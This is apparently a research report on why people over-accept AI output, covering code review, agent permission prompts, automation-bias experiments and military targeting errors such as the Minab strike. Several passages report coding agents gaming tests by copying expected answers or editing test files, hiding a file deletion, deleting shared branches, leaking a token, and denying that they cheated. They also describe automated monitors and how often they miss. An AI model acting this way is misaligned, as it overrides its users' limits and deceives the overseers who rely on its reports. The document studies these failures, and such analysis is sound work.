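Developers don't always keep the suggestions they accept. Sabouri, Eibl and colleagues (2025), in *Trust dynamics in AI-assisted development*, surveyed 29 developers and observed 10 at work. The developers often changed their minds about whether to trust a suggestion, and so kept only 52%. Pressing the accept key can mean "let me try this", so a log that counts key presses will overstate how much code people approved. The 52% figure doesn't separate developers who reread a suggestion and disliked it from those who removed it because the program crashed, and only the second group would fit the pattern of looking closely only after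 something breaks.

*How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) describes behavior closer to the opposite of vibe coding. Developers often treated suggestions as drafts, going back and forth between the task description, the AI's suggestions and their own edits in a sequence the paper calls "trust but verify". However, they were more likely to accept a suggestion when the task felt either very familiar or very unfamiliar. Someone who knows the task well can judge the code quickly, while someone who doesn't know it at all has little to judge by except whether the program runs.

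A small study suggests that beginners' trust in a code assistant follows its results. Gardella, Bolton and Riggs (2026) had 27 novice programmers work with Copilot. They could not show that those who trusted it more at the start complied with it more. But those who complied more performed better, and those who performed better trusted it more afterwards. These correlations among novices are what we would expect if working code earns trust, but they can't show whether that trust led anyone to read less of the code.

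### What users of agents approve and when they interrupt

Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so we can infer little from that figure alone about how closely users looked. But users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval. They may only have wanted a different approach, but the rejections show that users do push back before anything has failed, at least when they are reviewing a plan rather than another command.

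To find out what users miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and had them work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command that would never run. The testers stopped the command 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Research on AI-written code still lacks a measured detection rate like this one, although the testers were judging a single command, not a program. The result is also the best evidence that people let things through when nothing has gone wrong yet. However, the testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they would have lost nothing if a file had been destroyed. Those who had clicked through 50 requests may have been hastier from the start, in which case fatigue explains less of the decline. Anthropic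 was also arguing for replacing these requests with an automated check, which stopped 89% of the same commands. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found the basic result easy to believe, writing in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that "confirmation fatigue is real" (Willison, 2026).

A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval requests switched off, and users tend to do this more as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one uninterrupted stretch of the agent's work), compared with 5% for newer users.

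Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch, stepping in when something goes wrong or needs redirecting. For those users, scrutiny after failure would be deliberate. This is plausible, but the stated causes of interruptions are mixed. In 32% of cases the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of the increase may also occur because users who have switched off approval requests have to interrupt to stop a bad command, when they could otherwise have refused it. We also can't tell from the 9% figure how many of the other turns deserved an interruption.

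### What happens after a failure

Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents in which its agents misbehaved, and its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* mentions three. One agent deleted branches (parallel versions of a project) from a shared server, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a live database.

In the branch case, which Anthropic adapted from its log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine, and had not clearly approved anything beyond the vague request. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone saw the delete command and let it run, so this may have been over-acceptance or just a badly worded instruction.

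Anthropic then tuned an automated check, called auto mode, to examples of this kind. A second model examines risky actions before they run and blocks destructive ones that the user hasn't clearly authorised. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. Later, Anthropic changed the check so that the model is given information on whether a project contains unsaved work before a command that could discard it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

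A company that adds a check after each incident is learning from failure, as most of engineering does. This works if the first failure is tolerable. For example, a team may be able to restore a deleted branch from someone's copy, but it can't make a leaked password secret again.

### When it makes sense to wait for an error

Waiting is often the efficient choice, and simple arithmetic shows when. Suppose that reading a change takes r minutes. As before, p is the share of changes that are right and d is the share of faulty ones that the reader catches. Let v be the share of faults that show themselves at once, c the minutes it takes to fix one of those, and C the minutes lost to a fault that stays hidden. Reading first saves time if

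r < (1 − p) × d × [v × c + (1 − v) × C]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that reading a change takes 10 minutes, one change in ten is faulty, and the reader catches half of the faults. If every fault crashes the program immediately and takes 20 minutes to fix, reading saves an average of one minute per change, less than the 10 it takes, so the developer should run the code without reading it first. Now suppose that one fault in ten stays hidden and eventually causes 40 hours of work. Reading then saves about 13 minutes per change and is worth doing, even though only one change in a hundred contains a hidden fault. The formula slightly overstates the benefit of reading because it applies the same catch rate to hidden and obvious faults.

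Much everyday programming resembles the first case. Tests run in seconds, and version control saves earlier versions of a project, so a developer can undo a bad edit. In a study of agent autonomy, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

Security holes are more like the second case. A program that skips the certificate check, as every program did in Mousavi and colleagues' experiment, still connects normally and returns the right data, so a developer who waits for a visible failure may have no reason to look until there is an attack.

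Waiting for something to break also fails when the agent has found a way to pass the tests without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Tang and colleagues' participants met a primitive example in the path-finding puzzle, where Copilot had written the expected sample answers into the program. Anyone who ran only those samples would have seen correct results. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) studies this behaviour with a set of programming problems in which the agent can read and edit every file in its folder, including the tests, so it can copy the expected answers or change the tests until they pass. The researchers also kept some tests hidden from the agent, but these improved the detection of cheating only minimally. A language model that judged the work itself was highly effective in clear-cut cases.

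Tests can also leave out part of the task. In one scenario from *Why do models task game*, an agent has to make a chart display in under 150 milliseconds and still look right. The automatic checks on the pull request don't measure speed or appearance, though a script in the project does. So the agent can mark unfinished work as ready for review, and the reviewer will see no failed check.

How often agents do such things varies widely by model. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the two worst results, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

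The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. The scenarios also cover more than rigged software tests. In one, an agent meant to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. A team therefore can't use the rates to estimate what share of its own pull requests is rigged. But the rates do suggest that a habit of trusting passed tests, formed while using one model, could be dangerous with another.

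Asking the agent whether it cheated is not a dependable check either. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked.

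## Why does a reviewer who does not understand the output tend to approve it?

A reviewer who can't follow a piece of machine output can check it anyway, send it back or approve it. Approval is often the cheapest choice for the reviewer, and a simpler version of the formula for when to read code first shows why. Checking any item pays when

p × L × d > c

Here p is the reviewer's estimate of the chance of an error (no longer the share of output that is right), L is the loss if an error gets through, d is still the detection rate, and c is now the time and effort the check takes.

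Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a reviewer believes 5% of items are wrong and that each missed error wastes 240 minutes. If the reviewer understands the output, a check takes 5 minutes and finds 80% of errors. It saves an expected 0.05 × 240 × 0.8 = 9.6 minutes, which is more time than it takes. A reviewer who doesn't understand the output first has to work out what it does, so the check takes 30 minutes and finds only 20% of errors. The expected saving falls to 2.4 minutes, far less than the time the check takes.

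Either handicap alone would make the check take more time than it saves. A slow check that found 80% of errors would take 30 minutes and save 9.6 on average, and a quick one that found 20% would take 5 minutes and save 2.4. The second reviewer's check would save more time than it takes only if they put the chance of an error above 62.5%, or expected to lose more than 50 hours to an error.

A reviewer who skips the check for this reason must still choose between approving the item and sending it back. Approving it unchecked loses p × L on average, which is 12 minutes here. Sending it back unchecked also takes time, through rework, waiting and perhaps an argument. If that adds up to more than 12 minutes, approving it unchecked loses the least time.

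A reviewer need not be lazy or biased to approve an item unread. If the reviewer's 5% estimate of the machine's error rate is right, doing so may be reasonable. It leads to over-acceptance when the machine is wrong more often than the reviewer believes, or when most of the loss from an error falls on someone else.

The fullest account of why code reviewers approve output they do not understand is *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, by Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026). They collected 38,709 articles and Reddit threads about code review and used a language model to sort a random sample of 3,100 into recurring claims, each tied to a verbatim quotation. From these claims they built, largely by hand, a causal map of 26 factors and 67 links. The "opinions" are documents, some of which may be machine-written, and they over-represent early adopters, vendors and people writing after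 an incident. The map is good evidence of what practitioners believe goes wrong, but Agarwal and colleagues offer it as a theory for others to test, and only experiments can show whether those beliefs are right.

### Fluent output hides its faults

Practitioners in the sample often complain that AI-written code is hard to review because it looks so good. One wrote that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard". In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (spinellis.gr), the computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis argues that a language model's faulty code tends to resemble correct code because the model generates probable text. Programmers make mistakes for many reasons, such as overload or an ambiguous specification, and a reviewer who thinks differently can often spot them.

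Spinellis also points out that a programmer who changes unfamiliar code by hand has to understand it first, or the change probably won't work. That safeguard is missing when a reviewer receives an AI's change that has already passed its automatic checks, so they can approve it while wrongly believing they understand it. Psychologists have found that people overrate their grasp of how things such as sewing machines and can openers work, an effect they call the illusion of explanatory depth. The least competent people may overrate themselves most, and researchers have also looked for this pattern in national-security scenarios. Spinellis applies these findings to code by analogy, without an experiment on reviewers.

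*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), from the Wharton School, reports the best-known recent experiments on accepting fluent answers. It defines "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little or no scrutiny. Across three experiments, 1,372 people tried to solve seven short puzzles that invite an intuitive but wrong answer. Most could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the intuitive wrong one to others, each with a short rationale.

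In the first experiment, with 359 people, those who had the assistant consulted it on about half of the puzzles. When they consulted it, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without the assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0% of the puzzles where it was set to be right and 31.5% of those where it was set to be wrong. Both figures include puzzles on which they didn't consult it. Access to the assistant also raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

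The 79.8% overstates how many people the assistant misled, because some of those who followed its bad advice would have given the same answer anyway. Its wrong answers were ones that people often reach by themselves, and participants without it got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The drop in correct answers from 45.8% to 31.5%, about one answer in seven, is a better measure of the harm. Shaw and Nave also didn't observe anyone's reasoning. They counted every wrong answer taken from the assistant as surrender, even if the person thought hard before agreeing with it.

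Some accounts of this work claim more than the experiments support. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* reports that users relied on the AI's judgement "even when they know it's wrong", but the rise in confidence suggests that they mostly didn't know it was wrong. Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents the findings as significant for anyone managing people, but the participants were solving puzzles, not reviewing work for an employer.

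Some evidence suggests that professionals also have misplaced confidence. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. They felt more confident and found the work less taxing with the AI, even when they had changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Their confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases. A reviewer who feels this confident has little reason to look again, because a believable answer has already lowered their estimate of p.

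### There is no author to ask

When a colleague's code looks odd, a reviewer can ask what it is for. The person who prompted an agent usually knows what the change should achieve, but often doesn't know why the code does it that way. Agarwal and colleagues argue that this slows reviewers down, because they have to reconstruct the intention, and leaves them without a standard for judging whether the code is right. Developers have always reviewed code they didn't write, so one practitioner's claim that "You can't meaningfully review code you didn't write and don't understand" is too strong.

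A reviewer can ask the agent to explain its code and will usually get a fluent reply, but this helps only if people can tell a good explanation from a bad one. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer 30 questions about science, logic and probability. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model, that argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong. Talking with the model changed people's minds much more than just being told its answer. Arguments for true answers were more persuasive than arguments for false ones only when participants had started out very confident.

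The researchers had told the models to defend false answers, which people don't normally ask a coding agent to do. An agent that has made a mistake may still defend it confidently. That defence then makes the reviewer more likely to approve the output but no more likely to find the mistake.

### Rebuilding the reasoning takes effort

Psychologists long held that automation bias occurs only when people do several tasks at once. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, links the related problem of complacency to conditions in which manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. If automation bias did occur only under such conditions, a reviewer checking a single pull request or candidate target would be fairly safe from it.

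Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed 40 of the 890 papers they found in a search of the literature from 1983 to 2015. Six of the 40 were from health care. Automation bias appeared even when people had only one task, typically when the task was diagnosis rather than monitoring a display and the machine's output was complex to verify. Reviewing code and validating targets both fit that description fairly well. However, the studies reported bias in very different ways, and few gave a significance test against a control condition, so the link with verification effort is only an association.

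Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) tested the idea directly in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. They asked 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe medicines for nine imaginary patients. Each case contained one prescription that the students should have refused. The software gave a correct alert, gave no alerts, or missed the bad prescription and raised a false alarm about a safe one.

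| Software support | Missed the bad prescription | Withheld the safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 49% | 7% |
| Correct alert | 8% | 5% |
| Missed error and false alarm | 78% | 64% |

The middle column counts errors of omission, and the bottom figure on the right counts errors of commission. Both were very common when the software was wrong, even though the researchers had told the students that the alerts were occasionally incorrect and to always check them against a built-in drug reference.

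If effort causes the bias, the bias should be worse in harder cases. Students were no more biased in cases with 17 pieces of information than in cases with six, and interruptions made no difference either. However, students working without alerts made about as many errors in the long cases as in the short ones. The extra information may therefore not have made the task much harder, which weakens this evidence against the effort explanation.

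People made errors even though a fairly easy check was available throughout, which is harder to reconcile with the formula. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which some people followed wrong advice after looking at everything they needed to refute it, an effect known as "looking but not seeing".

### A good record, or just no visible failures

After a long run of good output, a reviewer reasonably expects fewer errors. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes the risk this creates in medicine, where people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable and they are handling several tasks at the end of a shift.

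Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for a similar effect in code review. They studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests in public GitHub projects during the first seven months of 2025. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of the reviewers' work to 42.4% in the latest tenth, while comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

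Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they acknowledge that they did not measure whether the agents' code improved. Approval rose more closely with each reviewer's experience than with the calendar date, which is some evidence against better agents being the cause. The fall in comments is weaker evidence for habituation than they suggest, because better code would also attract fewer comments. The reviewers were not rubber-stamping, since even in the latest tenth, more than half of the reviews ended without approval.

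*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up using the same data, slightly weakens the case for habituation. It found that the comments reviewers still wrote were no less specific, varied or actionable than their early ones. This is consistent with reviewers examining fewer changes closely, but also with their examining every change closely and finding fewer problems.

Agarwal and colleagues report the opposite trend in another collection of GitHub projects. The share of merged agent-written pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the rate for human-written ones. Both findings could be true, since more changes may be getting reviewed while reviews become easier to pass. The amount of review also depends on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the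 change was the developer who had set the agent to work. The comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5%.

People may also assume a model is reliable when they haven't seen it make mistakes. Some of Jones and colleagues' participants learned after each conversation whether their final answer was correct. They relied on a consistently right model 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the wrong model persuaded people 48% of the time and the right one 38%. Trust started high, before people had seen the model do well, and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes.

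These five short conversations about puzzles were very different from months of professional review, but reviewers at work often lack feedback too. A developer may never learn that a merged change contains a security hole, and an analyst may never learn what a strike hit. For them, p can stay low no matter how often the machine is wrong.

### Volume and fatigue

Agents increase the number of items to review much faster than companies hire reviewers. In Agarwal and colleagues' map, a heavier load makes reviewers look less closely and wears down their willingness to do the job well. One practitioner described an engineer who has 200 AI-written pull requests in a sprint (usually a week or two) and ends up "skimming, not reading". Teams can spend more of their time on review, but that can be tiring. Another practitioner found reading AI-generated code for a few hours more draining than writing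 code for twice as long.

Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands is still the clearest measurement of the decline. Testers caught the commands far less often late in a session than early on. Evidence on time pressure is more mixed. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites work that found automation bias especially strong under time pressure, in ambiguous or rare cases, and where the interface encourages people to accept by default.

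Shaw and Nave's second experiment suggests that haste mainly affects how well people check an answer. They gave 228 of 485 participants 30 seconds per puzzle. Those who consulted the assistant followed its wrong answers 72.3% of the time, compared with 74.6% among people with no time limit. But when people with the time limit did not follow a wrong answer, they were less likely to give the right one. The researchers scored unanswered puzzles as wrong, which may explain part of this difference.

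When there are many items, a drop in detection can let through a lot of errors:

errors passed = N × e × (1 − d)

N is the number of items and e is the share that are actually wrong, whatever the reviewer believes. As an illustration, suppose a team reviews 1,000 items, 10% are wrong and the reviewers catch half of the errors, so 50 errors pass. If agents raise the number of items to 10,000 and the overloaded reviewers catch only 20% of the errors, 800 pass, which is sixteen times as many errors from ten times as many items. If reviewers still caught only 20%, the machine's error rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.6% to bring the number back to 50.

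Correcting the reviewers' beliefs wouldn't necessarily change this. Even if a reviewer knew that 10% of items were wrong, a 30-minute check of each item might still catch only a fifth of the errors. If each missed error loses the team four hours, a check saves an average of only 4.8 minutes, so skipping it is the right decision for the team as well. Skipping it becomes a mistake for the team when the real loss is sufficiently larger than the one the reviewer takes into account.

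### Who pays for a delay, and who pays for a mistake

When a reviewer delays approval, the delay is visible immediately and everyone knows who is causing it. A colleague is waiting to merge code, or a target is driving away. A wrong approval may come to light months later or never, and by then several people have signed off on it. If reviewers expect to bear only a tenth of a four-hour loss from a wrong approval, even those who understand the output gain just under one minute from a five-minute check, so they skip it.

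This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Nobody appears to have measured whether organisations blame reviewers more for delays than for approving mistakes. Thomas describes managers' quotas for AI-generated code, which reward output, and nothing comparable seems to reward a well-judged rejection. Agarwal and colleagues come closest to addressing blame. They argue that clear accountability makes reviews more thorough, and they quote a practitioner who recommends banning "the AI did it" as an excuse.

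A former senior military official told Washington Technology that the pressure to find targets grows as a conflict goes on, because forces work through their prepared list in about two weeks and then depend on how fast staff can generate more. The official didn't say that anyone had suffered for rejecting a target. Officers who approve an unlawful strike can also face prosecution, which few developers risk, so the balance of blame between approving and rejecting may differ between the two fields.

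Telling people that they are responsible may not be enough to make them check. *Check the box!* reports an experiment in which participants chose job candidates with an AI system's help. Some were told that they were responsible, and others that the system could make errors. On the first task, the "responsible" group spent an average of 55 seconds on one set of detailed information, the warned group 74 seconds and the control group 48 seconds. These differences are weak evidence, because each group had only about 30 people and individual times varied widely. In the early automation-bias research, pilots who felt accountable double-checked more, but a line in the instructions may not make people feel accountable.

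### When the reviewer feels the loss

If the formula is roughly right, reviewers should check more when they bear more of the loss. Shaw and Nave's third experiment supports this. Of 450 online participants, about half earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. When they consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, 92.2% against 87.6%, so they had become better at judging when to rely on it, not just more suspicious. They still accepted more than half of its wrong answers.

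The experiment changed payment and feedback together, so it can't show which of them helped. Jones and colleagues' results suggest that feedback accounted for much of the improvement. If so, people may have checked more because they had seen the assistant make mistakes, which raises p, rather than because they had money at stake, which raises L.

Money also has limits as an incentive. In an experiment reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), AI advice that was almost always wrong made people less willing to admit that they didn't know the answer, even though they had an incentive to be accurate. For a reviewer who doesn't understand the output, "I can't judge this" is often the honest answer. The paper doesn't establish why people became less willing to say so. They may have trusted the AI, or having an answer in front of them may have made it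 feel less risky to commit to one. The experiment also didn't test advice that is usually right, which is closer to what most reviewers see.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that reviewers know how good their own checks are. Someone who wrongly thinks they understand the output may believe that a 5-minute look finds 80% of errors when it finds only 20%. They will check every item and feel diligent, but let most errors through. An outsider who recorded only whether a check took place would not notice the problem.

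People also differ in ways the four terms don't capture. Shaw and Nave found that participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while those who did better on a test of reasoning ability resisted them more often. Practitioners in Agarwal and colleagues' sample describe sceptics who read every line of AI-written code as if a confident but mediocre junior had written it. Such a reviewer may check even when the expected gain is negative, and may sometimes catch errors that others miss.

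Measuring losses in minutes works tolerably well for software bugs that a team can fix, but not for deaths. An average also hides the difference between many small errors and one catastrophe. The laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, so an officer can't skip the check just because it is expected to save little time.

Finally, the formula treats each item separately, but a review also prepares the reviewer for the next one. Agarwal and colleagues argue that shallow reviews build up "comprehension debt", a growing body of code that nobody on the team understands. Reviewers who skip a check because it takes 30 minutes learn nothing about that part of the program, so the next change to it will be at least as hard to check.

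## What happened when AI-assisted targeting and intelligence went wrong?

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had asked a chatbot about the cargo, believed its wrong answer and used AI to write it up. The incident ended without harm because officials checked in time. It is the closest known military case to a developer approving code without understanding it.

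Most of the other known cases ended in deaths, but a death alone doesn't show that reviewers over-accepted the machine's output. Armed forces seldom publish enough to establish whether the machine was wrong and whether a competent check would have revealed the error, so public accounts rely heavily on anonymous officials.

### The Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported the episode in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, a CNN exclusive based on accounts from four unnamed people who knew about it. According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an analyst at a special operations command queried a chatbot using intelligence about the Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals)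 and concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to turn the findings into an intelligence report in the standard format, which circulated within the military.

U.S. commanders treated an analyst's report on a Chinese ship's cargo as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials examined the intelligence behind the report more closely. They found that the analyst had used an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo, and called off the boarding.

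The analyst could have checked the chatbot's answer against the manifest data. The commanders had only the report, and Schuler notes that its familiar format apparently made the analysis look like conventional intelligence work. A developer reviewing an agent's pull request gets the code as well as the agent's summary, but the commanders were more like someone approving a pull request from its description alone, with apparently no sign that an AI had helped to write it.

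The officials checked the report late, but before anything had visibly gone wrong, so this case does not fit the pattern of looking closely only after a failure. It is unclear what made them check, though the stakes may have been enough. One of CNN's sources said that the report "almost started a war", and an officer who expects a loss on that scale has reason to check even when a mistake seems unlikely. But the stakes were just as high when the report first arrived, and the preparations went ahead anyway. Commanders can recall an aircraft, so they may have sensibly used the preparation time to check, or they may have come close to not checking at all.

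CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying, so it is hard to judge how bad the chatbot's mistake was. The Pentagon did not answer CNN, and Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, gave no immediate comment to the news agency AFP, whose summary The Straits Times published as *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The Maritime Executive calls the mistake a hallucination, meaning that the model made something up. An analyst should find an invented cargo easier to catch than a plausible misreading of, say, industrial machine parts.

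The analyst's approval still looks like over-acceptance, since officials who examined the underlying intelligence found the error. The Maritime Executive reports that, according to CNN's sources, comparable errors had occurred before and the military had no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in target identification. Outsiders can't tell whether such errors are common without knowing how many AI-assisted reports analysts write.

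### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two cruise missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and reported 157 people killed, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

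Other counts differ. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek analysis (O'Connor, 2026), reports 156 civilians killed, including 120 children. A July letter to the Pentagon from Senator Schiff's office (2026) cites reports of at least 175 dead, about 120 of them children. According to EconoTimes, a separate UN communication from July cited information that at least 168 people had died, but did not present this as a final count.

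The Pentagon opened an independent investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. It had not released the findings by 26 November, when O'Connor's article appeared. The fullest account of them is a September Bloomberg investigation based on what people involved in the internal review said. Almost everything the public knows about AI's part in the strike therefore comes from insiders describing an unpublished inquiry.

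The error began in a US database that still listed the school's site, once part of a military compound, as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven then included the site among those recommended for attack on the first day. In March, CNN's sources gave a compatible account, relayed by Military Times, that Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated intelligence supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service.

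According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises Los Angeles Times reporting, a US intelligence analyst had flagged changes at the site years earlier, in 2019, using a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database.

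The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

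A person looking at pictures of the site might have caught the mistake. Walls and separate entrances appear to have cut the school off from the base by 2017, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter that relays Bloomberg's findings. A commercial satellite image from 2018 already showed a football pitch and playground markings. According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. That dates it to early 2019, so it may have shown a school. If so, the age of the imagery can't fully explain the mistake. However, the military's images may have been less clear than the commercial ones, and there is no public account of who looked at them or for how long.

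### What people checked before the strike

Common Dreams reported that Democratic lawmakers asked the Pentagon in March whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it. The public still has no full answer to the second question.

Central Command reviewed its targets before the operation, according to The Decoder. But US doctrine does not require target vetting, an important step that checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate, and it remains unclear whether anyone vetted the Minab site. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign. If commanders did skip it, the failure is weak evidence of how well people review targets. It would reflect worse on human review if vetters checked the site and missed the school, although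 vetters who consulted the same database could easily have repeated its error.

Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site. Bloomberg linked their absence to staff cuts. Erfan reports that Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one and that the Pentagon as a whole cut such staff by about 90%. Current and former members of the programme told ProPublica that nobody can know whether a stronger team would have helped the military avoid civilian casualties in Iran.

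Maven also shortened the work on lists of proposed targets, from hours in earlier conflicts to minutes. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review the intelligence and make sure a target is legitimate.

Bloomberg's sources said that some Central Command personnel placed too much confidence in Maven's recommendations. According to Erfan, some had expected Maven to flag the outdated or inconsistent intelligence on Minab, but it did not. Approving the wrong recommendation was an error of commission, while treating the lack of a warning as reassurance was an error of omission, and seemingly a serious one here. The staff were apparently relying on a check that Palantir, Maven's maker, did not regard as its job. The company told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data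 nor identifying intelligence deficiencies".

However, the judgement of "too much confidence" was made after the event, and people who know the outcome tend to overestimate how obvious the warning signs were. It would be more persuasive with a count of the other outdated entries the same staff caught, but no such count is public.

### People, records or software?

The news site Semafor and the law professor Rebecca Crootof have blamed people and records rather than AI for Minab. A good deal supports their view. The database entry was wrong before Maven used it, and staff working by hand from the same database could have chosen the same building. A similar mistake happened without AI in 1999, when US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Intelligence officers had picked the wrong building with the help of outdated maps, and the databases meant to protect such sites still listed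 the embassy at its old address.

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, also puts the responsibility on people. According to The Decoder, he told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He said targeting had withered as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do it. Former officials who spoke to O'Connor thought the AI systems had largely worked as programmed and that the humans behind them might have been unable to keep up.

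David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Bloomberg did not report that Maven had ordered or carried out the attack. Even if a person did make the decision, that person could still have trusted the machine's output too much.

The outdated record and the reliance on Maven are also compatible explanations. A wrong entry causes harm only if nobody catches it. If Bloomberg's sources are right, Maven made errors harder to catch by cutting the time people had to check, and some staff assumed that the software would catch what they missed. That is a smaller role than Erfan's headline suggests, and the newsletter's text lists outdated intelligence and the loss of civilian-harm staff as causes alongside AI.

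### What changed after Minab

Palantir said there was no evidence its software was to blame. According to Erfan, after the strike it nevertheless added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for reasons to disqualify it and flag inaccuracies that human reviewers missed. Some targeting experts also want to connect the separate databases and automatically compare targets with public services such as Google Maps, so that a person can look at anything odd. The Pentagon has since announced an initiative on AI agents, which The Decoder sees as a step in that direction.

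Comparing the target with an ordinary map might well have stopped the Minab strike, if the map labelled the school. But an automatic check can also make people less careful. As an invented example, suppose reviewers catch 50% of bad targets, and a new check catches a fifth of those they miss. Together they catch 60%. If the reviewers then relax and catch only 30% themselves, the combined rate falls to 44%, less than the reviewers caught without the check. Neither Palantir nor the Pentagon appears to have published real figures. Some staff reportedly relied on Maven to flag bad data when it had no such function, and they have more reason to rely on it now.

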